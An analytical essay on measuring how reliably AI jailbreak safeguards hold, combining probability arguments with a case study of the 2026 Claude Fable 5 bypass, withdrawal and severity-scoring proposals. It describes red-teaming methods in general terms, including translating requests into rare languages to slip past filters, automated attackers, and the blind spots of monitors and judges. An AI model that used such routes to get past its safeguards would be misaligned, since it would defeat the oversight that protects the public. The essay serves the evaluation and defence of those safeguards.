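If one use in 100,000 is adversarial, and each adversarial use has a 50% chance of causing a $10 million loss, adversarial use adds an expected loss of $50 per use. This amount does not depend on the average failure rate in ordinary use, however low that rate is.

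Assessing a risk can also change it. Grossi (2025) suggests in *What are the odds?* that alarm about nuclear accidents slowed research into safer reactors and left the world relying on older, less safe ones. Similarly, a developer who published B's failure rate for each language would help other developers fix failures in the tenth language, but would also show attackers which language to use.

### Problems with unweighted worst cases

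One way to avoid forecasts is to choose the safeguard with the lowest worst-case failure rate. The probabilist's main objection is that far-fetched conditions could then decide the choice. Suppose a new safeguard fails on 0.01% of inputs in every living language but always fails in Sumerian, while A still fails on 1% of inputs in every language, including Sumerian. Under the worst-case rule, we would choose A, even though the new safeguard fails a hundredth as often in every living language.

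Someone who left Sumerian off the list of conditions would presumably do so because hardly anyone will use it, which is a judgement about probability. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that, in machine learning generally, finding the model with the best worst case over all possible conditions is impossible without restricting how the conditions may differ. They add that training for the worst case tends to produce overly cautious models, because the worst outcomes are unlikely in practice.

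These are strong objections, but a developer can decide which conditions are plausible enough to include without giving each a precise probability. Developers also shouldn't leave out a condition just because it is rare in ordinary use if attackers can easily choose it. Ordinary users almost never write to a chatbot in Sumerian, but an attacker who learned that a safeguard fails in that language could ask another model to translate a request.

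Extreme caution also blocks legitimate use. Amer and colleagues argue that developers cannot assume refusals are harmless, since a blocked answer might have contained a warning, a remedy or evidence that the policy was wrong. False positives were also an issue when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. A worst-case rule therefore needs a limit on false positives, and setting that limit means deciding how much legitimate use to give up for protection against rare conditions.

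### Chances over possible futures

Eastwood and colleagues propose a measure between the average and the worst case. They treat the conditions a model will meet as random draws, and ask how likely it is that the model's error will stay below a limit. For a safeguard, each draw is a possible future with its own mix of inputs Q. If M is the probability distribution over these futures, the measure is

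S(t) = the probability, under M, that R(Q) is at most t.

Suppose the tenth condition makes up 0.1% of use in 95% of possible futures and 18.1% in the other 5%. A still fails 1% of the time in every future. B's failure rate equals the tenth condition's share of use, so it averages 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 18.1% = 1% across futures.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate over all futures | 1% | 1% |
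| Chance that the failure rate stays under 2% | 100% | 95% |
| Chance that it stays under 0.5% | 0% | 95% |
| Chance of no failure in 100 requests | 37% | 86% |

Which safeguard is better depends on the developer's goal and required level of confidence. A developer who cannot tolerate a failure rate above 2% has reason to choose A, whereas one who hopes to avoid any failure in a small trial has reason to choose B. The lowest limit that a developer can be 95% sure of meeting is 0.1% with B and 1% with A. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to 18.1% with B but stays at 1% with A.

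The statistician Peter Walley objected that a distribution over distributions has to reduce to a single distribution to guide action. Singh and colleagues use this point to argue that M leaves no real uncertainty about which distribution will apply. This is right for one request, because averaging over all the futures gives one mixture under which A and B each fail 1% of the time.

But a provider handles many requests in the same future, so failures across those requests are linked. With a million requests, A would fail about 10,000 times in any future. B would fail about 1,000 times in most futures and 181,000 times in the rest. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, A and B are still equally bad on average. If the provider could cope with 20,000 failures but not with 181,000, A is better. The probabilist can include this in the expected harm, but needs the whole distribution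 of failure rates, not just the average. The example therefore supports reducing breadth to probability in this broad sense, but not to a single failure rate.

M is hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that a safeguard keeps its failure rate under 2% in at least 95% of futures, a tester would need about 60 independently drawn futures without an exception, by the 3/n rule. Each future would need about 150 tests without a failure, or 9,000 tests in total. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve that extends beyond the worst condition in the data, so they don't have to assume that it is the worst possible. How far the curve extends depends on a choice about smoothing, which amounts to an assumption about future conditions. In any case, neither languages that a tester picked for convenience nor conditions that attackers choose are random draws from the future.

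### When no single distribution is justified

Sometimes there is too little evidence to choose M. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, points out that once a model can write code, anyone can foresee that people may jailbreak it to write malware. It is much less clear how to assign this a probability before the model is widely used.

Conditions that nobody has foreseen are harder still. Grossi gives the example of a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four kinds of protection all fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once those before it have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Adding one unknown protection with the same chance of failure reduces this to about 3.1%, and adding four reduces it to 0.39%. The estimate depends heavily on how many unknown protections one assumes, and there is no evidence for any number. The same problem arises when a developer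 sets aside part of a distribution for unknown kinds of attack.

An alternative is to use a set of probability distributions, an approach known as imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. An experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg gives one reason to use such sets. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies that blue is more probable than red, so no single distribution fits both.

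With imprecise probabilities, the chance of red is one third and the chance of blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds. Both preferences then make sense as a preference for known odds. On another interpretation, people suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds. That suspicion would be reasonable for safeguards, since attackers influence which conditions occur. A probabilist could also use this suspicion to explain the preferences without imprecise probabilities, by including the manipulation in the forecast.

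Robust Bayesian analysis applies a similar idea to test results. The analyst starts from several reasonable prior opinions rather than one, updates each on the evidence and reports the range of results. Suppose a safeguard passes 1,000 tests without a failure. Before testing, one expert expected a failure rate of 0.1% and gave this estimate as much weight as 1,000 tests. Another expected 5% and gave this as much weight as 100 tests. Their updated estimates are 0.05% and 0.45%. After 10,000 tests without a failure, they would be about 0.01% and 0.05%.

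*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to estimate the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. Such estimates can make disagreements more visible. If both experts' opinions follow Beta distributions, then after the first 1,000 tests the optimist should see a 67% chance that the next 1,000 inputs of the same kind produce no failure, while the sceptic should see a 4% chance.

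Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weight each type of task by its expected share of use and assume that every task starts in a new chat. The method therefore does not cover agents whose early mistakes affect later steps.

The set of opinions must have limits. If it includes every starting probability from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence leaves the range just as wide, so the analyst learns nothing. Someone has to judge which opinions are reasonable enough to include, so the probabilist's point about plausibility applies again.

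A set of probabilities does not always determine a decision. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst expected result is best. Maximality means rejecting an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. If we know only that the tenth condition's share will be between 0.1% and 18.1%, we must choose A under maximin but may choose either safeguard under maximality.

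Singh and colleagues argue that choosing between the average and the worst case is partly a value judgement, and that a system's users are often better placed to make it than its developers. In their example, an engineer trains a medical model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. An AI developer could publish failure rates for each condition, so that a company serving mostly Swedish speakers could apply its own weights to them.

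In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against imprecise probabilities altogether. Elga uses a pair of bets, but the argument works equally well with filters. Suppose a developer can buy two filters, one after the other, for 10 units each. Attackers will use either text or images, but the developer has no idea which. One filter prevents 25 units of harm if they use text, and the other prevents 25 if they use images. Buying only one filter would either gain 15 units or lose 10, so a cautious developer could refuse both. But buying both is certain to gain 5.

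This is a good reason to assess safeguards together, but it does not show that the developer needs a precise probability for text attacks. Maximin also recommends both filters if the developer chooses between complete plans. Some philosophers have proposed rules that allow imprecise probabilities but forbid refusing both bets, as Elga has acknowledged in an erratum.

### Vassilev's argument against complete protection

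If any input could become common, a developer might want a safeguard that never fails. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that "no finite set of guardrails" withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent, finite set of mathematical rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a "checker" that verifies statements about forbidden prompts. The main steps are:

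1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one produces another.
2. Consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
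4. The length of this program grows only with the logarithm of n. For large n, the program is shorter than n but outputs x, which contradicts the statement.

So for large n, there are true statements of this kind that the checker can never verify. But these statements are about the lengths of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that would output it. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy blocks. The search in step 3 also assumes that a program can pick out the forbidden prompts, and such a program could block them too. The argument therefore does not establish that any forbidden prompt gets through, and a filter that blocked every prompt would be a counterexample to that claim.

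Vassilev extends the result to models with a limit on prompt length, but the same gap remains. Such models accept only finitely many prompts, so a complete table of correct decisions exists in principle, though it would be far too large to build.

The conclusion may still be true of today's systems. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, which is better evidence for the conclusion than the proof is.

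Amer and colleagues proved a more limited result in November 2026. If a model could produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given output is forbidden. No algorithm can do this for some policies, including one that forbids all programs that would eventually perform a harmful action. A filter that blocks everything forbidden under such a policy must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

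This rules out perfect accuracy for those policies, but a filter can still block every forbidden output with a very low error rate. For any fixed distribution of outputs and any small δ, some finite list covers all but a fraction δ of what the model produces. A filter that allows only the permitted items on that list never lets a forbidden output through, and blocks a permitted one less than δ of the time. But no single method can construct such filters for every list when the policy is undecidable. The theorem also does not apply to a model with a fixed limit on output length.

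A developer can sometimes enforce a rule perfectly by controlling actions instead of judging text. If every action an agent takes must first pass through a monitor, the monitor can block a specified action every time, such as a call to a particular command. This does not help when the harm is giving a person dangerous information.

A demand that a safeguard never fail is therefore incomplete unless it also limits how many harmless requests the safeguard may block. Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary. Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating safeguards and limiting the damage when one fails, to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The advice is sensible, although the proof does not support it.

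## The Fable 5 dispute and how to state a safety claim

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a long account of how testers had attacked its safeguards and where they had succeeded. It never claimed that the safeguards were perfect. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because of one reported bypass, and Anthropic withdrew the model. There was plenty of evidence about the safeguards, but no agreed standard for which failures were serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

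### The January 2026 test

Fable 5's safeguards were modelled on a system that Anthropic had described in January in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system has two layers. A probe that needs little compute checks the model's internal activations in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate classifier. Whether the response is blocked depends on both scores combined.

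Testers competed for rewards by looking for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. After about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, nobody had found a jailbreak that worked on all eight. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, worked on more than five.

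Whether that attack contradicts the headline result, "no universal jailbreak", depends on the definition of the term. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a subject. Six out of eight is a majority, so the testers may have found one by that definition.

The same paper gives results for three earlier designs. A "high-risk" attack is one that worked on more than five questions.

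| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per attempt, but the counts of these attacks are too small to show that it was more robust than the others. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the rate for the oldest system, that chance would be 12%.

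Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak for the system in the third row in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Finding none in a bounty therefore doesn't show that none exist, and the final system's zero comes from about a third as many attempts.

Total hours can also mislead. If every hour had the same chance of success, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak would imply that finding one takes at least 579 hours on average. But the one universal attack on the second system took 100 hours to develop. If 100 people had each spent 17 hours on the final system, none of them would have worked long enough to find an attack like that.

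Attackers' tools then improved. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack in February. In April, the Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This is a reason to doubt that a search that failed in January would still fail in April, though it does not overturn the January result, because GPT-5.5 had different safeguards.

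### The evidence before release

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who defend important software. It later did the same with the 5.1 versions. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, usually answers instead. Anthropic wrote that it expected these safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts.

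Several groups tested the cybersecurity safeguards before the launch.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, then for some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
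| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days | One working exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 published jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single questions |

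The first and last rows both concern single questions about cyberattacks. None of the 30 published jailbreaks worked on these questions, but the Institute's testers needed only a few hours to make a new one that did. As in other comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks, the safeguard looked much stronger when tested against the fixed list.

The private bounty adds little evidence about Fable 5. The public bounty produced two successes in 100,000 attempts. Even if Fable 5 had been ten times as easy to break as the model in the public bounty, the private bounty's 2,000 attempts would have produced no success about two thirds of the time.

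Anthropic also acknowledged that bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do both. The Institute called its results interim and warned against using the times it reported to compare Fable 5 with other models.

### Launch, withdrawal and return

Shortly after the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to bypass some of the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon contacted government officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success.

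The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model in this way, according to CNAS.

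On June 26, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to catch the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

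### How serious was the bypass?

Officials treated the bypass as a threat to national security. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed how to reach dangerous parts of the underlying Mythos model. One official said other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude and said the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

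Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The Amazon researchers had used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to get code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. By Anthropic's account, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

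Most of the outside security researchers who commented publicly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was out of proportion. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that about 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. The signers argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could do similar work, and that defenders needed this kind of help.

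The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic and the signatories judged the bypass by its output, which was available elsewhere. Officials were more concerned about the model behind the safeguards, which could do much more. A harmless bypass can still be evidence that a dangerous one exists, because jailbreaks can sometimes be extended. The Institute's testers had extended one from single questions to parts of longer tasks in about two days.

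But that worry was not new on June 12. The Institute's findings, which Anthropic published at launch, already included jailbreaks for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Amazon report added one more narrow bypass, and nothing made public since then shows that it gave access to abilities unique to Mythos. On the public evidence, Anthropic's view of this bypass is more convincing. The severity of the bypass does not settle whether the earlier findings should have delayed the release.

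Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. Kahn reported this two weeks before the new classifier appeared. The classifier blocks the reported technique, so the first prediction was too pessimistic, at least for that technique. The increase in false positives supports the second prediction.

### What Anthropic's claims covered

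"Blocked in over 99% of cases" is a claim about chance. It gives a failure rate for attempts that use a single technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier specifically to stop, so it has little bearing on other techniques. An attacker could also keep retrying, but Anthropic says the few responses that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

"No universal jailbreak found" is a claim only about jailbreaks that work across many tasks. If ten dangerous tasks each had a separate jailbreak that worked on that task alone, attackers could complete all ten, yet no universal jailbreak would exist. Someone who wants to do one harmful thing needs only one narrow jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that some automated attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim.

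There is still good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks. An attack on a company's network takes many steps, and an attacker with only narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one for each blocked step, which takes time and makes detection more likely. The claim's reliability also depends on how thoroughly testers searched for jailbreaks.

In September, Anthropic changed its wording and wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. The company describes such a jailbreak as universal, easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on a model that offers attackers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find might not qualify, so the September claim is weaker than the June one, although the outside testers of Fable 5.1 did not report a universal jailbreak either.

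0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is probably too low because the model's withdrawal cut testing short. The decline suggests that Anthropic is blocking known attacks, but testing against a fixed catalogue doesn't measure how hard it is to find new ones.

### The price of a safety margin

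Anthropic could make Fable 5's safeguards stricter because it was willing to block many harmless requests. Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets a request slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless material in the margin. In June, Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor in this sense. But a wider margin creates more opportunities for minor jailbreaks, since getting a harmless answer that the classifier was meant to block counts as one. A raw count of jailbreaks could therefore rise when a developer makes a safeguard more cautious.

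Each time a provider widens the margin, it tends to block more harmless requests for every additional harmful one it stops. Suppose a provider receives a million cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. With a wider margin, it catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 10%. The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 50,000 more harmless ones, or 5,550 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests could lead to an attack on a hospital, but not if they only ask for what a weaker model would provide.

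For Fable 5, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The January system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Passing a blocked request to Opus 4.8 also disrupts the user less than an outright refusal would.

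Biology users were affected most, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Without a failure rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

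Anthropic also changed what counts as a failure in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. At least part of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June would therefore be allowed in September. Failure rates from before and after such a change measure different things, even if the test prompts are the same.

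### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks. It published a draft at the start of July, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on July 3. CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a week earlier. Both proposals address the same problem but divide it differently.

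| What the assessor asks | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what people can already get? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| For how many tasks or subjects does it work? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| Does it work only for single questions, or also for long conversations and agents? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
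| How easily can other people get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS's depth criterion would have helped describe the Institute's results, because the Institute's testers got answers to single questions within hours but could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. Anthropic covers some of this under breadth, reasoning that a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover every step of an attack. Anthropic's effort criterion separates a jailbreak that works on the first try from one that needs skilled work and many retries, while CNAS mentions skill only as a factor in how many people can reproduce the technique. Assessors would benefit from recording all five criteria.

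Anthropic adds up the scores on its four criteria to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor may raise the result, for example if the jailbreak exposes a serious flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns level 0, however broad or easy the technique is.

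The draft illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before then could have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability. Severity can therefore fall even if neither the jailbreak nor the model changes.

This makes sense as a measure of added harm, but it is a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, anyone can get help from that model, so jailbreaks of other companies' models add little harm. Those jailbreaks would get lower severity scores even though the other companies' safeguards had not improved. A developer should therefore report separately how often its safeguard failed and how much harm the failures added.

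By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain, so its severity would be 0. The government evidently thought the gain was larger. Applying the framework would have made clear that the two sides disagreed about whether other available models could produce the same results. This would not have settled the disagreement, but it would have given them a question they could test.

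The proposals also differ on who should judge a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic wants a standard shared by developers and governments, and intends to use the draft to decide how quickly it responds to new jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to collect reports, reproduce the attacks and assess their severity. An outside assessor has less reason than the developer to give a low score. Under either proposal, the score describes a jailbreak that someone has already found, and is not an estimate of how many others exist or how the safeguard will perform under new conditions.

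### Writing a claim that covers changed conditions

A safety case can deal with new conditions more directly. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To cover changed conditions, it needs to specify which conditions it covers, the evidence for each, how much the inputs may change before the evidence stops applying, which events would void the claim, and how the developer would notice those events.

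Anthropic included some of these parts when it said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of expert attack. It specified a type of attacker and a length of time, and it promised to update its defences if a universal jailbreak became public. But it did not say what should happen after a narrow jailbreak, the kind of failure that led to the withdrawal.

Here is how an imaginary developer might state a fuller claim about a model that passes flagged requests to a weaker one. All the figures are invented.

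1. This claim covers requests for help in building software exploits, made through our website or programming interface with the classifier switched on. It does not cover other subjects or copies of the model without the classifier. A failure is a response that gives more useful help than our weaker model would.
2. We tested twelve conditions, made up of four languages and three kinds of use: single questions, long conversations and tasks with tools. In each condition we sent 1,100 independently chosen harmful requests, and human graders found no failures. We are 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.5% in all twelve.
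3. We assume that no kind of request within a condition will become more than four times as common as it was in our test, apart from at most 1% of harmful requests. On that assumption, the safeguard will fail on no more than 3% of harmful requests.
4. The 3% limit does not apply to people who adapt their attacks to our safeguard. Two expert teams with automated tools spent 600 hours looking for a jailbreak that worked on at least half of our 20 test tasks, and found none. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, similar teams would need at least 200 hours on average.
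5. The claim expires after 90 days. It ends sooner if we change the model, the classifier or the policy, if anyone demonstrates a jailbreak that works on at least half of the test tasks, or if requests change by more than we assumed. We will then send all cybersecurity requests to the weaker model until we have repeated the tests.
6. Each week, we will grade randomly chosen conversations, including those the classifier did not flag, until we have found 150 harmful requests. We will publish the number of failures and the number of requests unlike those in our tests.

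The second statement needs more tests per condition because it covers twelve conditions at once. For a single condition, 600 tests without a failure would support a limit of 0.5%. But if each of twelve such limits had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 60%. To keep the total at 5%, each limit can have only about a 0.4% chance of being wrong, which takes 1,100 tests per condition, or 13,200 in all. The 0.5% limit then holds for any mix of the twelve conditions.

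The 3% in the third statement is the bound k · R(P) + ε, which adds 4 × 0.5% for changes within the conditions and 1% for requests outside the assumed limits. A developer who pooled the 13,200 tests could report a failure rate below about 0.02%. Both figures would be correct, but the lower one applies only if later requests have the same mix as the tests.

Monitoring is probably the hardest part to carry out. If an untested kind of request grew to 2% of harmful requests, a weekly sample of 150 harmful requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one example, which would be enough to start a closer check. But if one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request, the developer would have to examine about 150,000 conversations a week to find 150. It would need an automated judge for most of them, and that judge might miss the same requests as the classifier. Examining only flagged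 conversations would take less work, but it would leave out the harmful requests the classifier missed, which are the failures that matter most.

Monitoring also has a drawback for customers. Anthropic introduced a rule to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, and admitted that this hurt its relationship with them. A developer that promised to keep no data would have to rely more on outside reports, and should make a narrower safety claim.

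The limits assumed in such claims are guesses, since nobody knows in advance that a kind of request will become at most four times as common. But every prediction from a test needs some such assumption, even if the developer gives no number. Publishing the limit lets other people dispute it and the developer find out when it no longer holds.

Another objection is that a developer could choose easy conditions or write exceptions that excuse every failure. Outside testers can reduce this risk if they see the claim before release and add their own conditions. After the dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its models and their safeguards, which would make such a review possible.

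A written claim would not necessarily have prevented the export controls. Under the imaginary claim, the Amazon bypass would not have counted as a failure if Opus 4.8 could produce the same results, as Anthropic found it could. Officials worried about the underlying model might have rejected that definition, but they could have done so before June 9. The alternative then was a stricter test or a later release, rather than the sudden withdrawal of a model people were already using. The response could also have been more limited. CNAS lists several steps short of cutting off public access, including fixing the particular jailbreak and checking users' identities.
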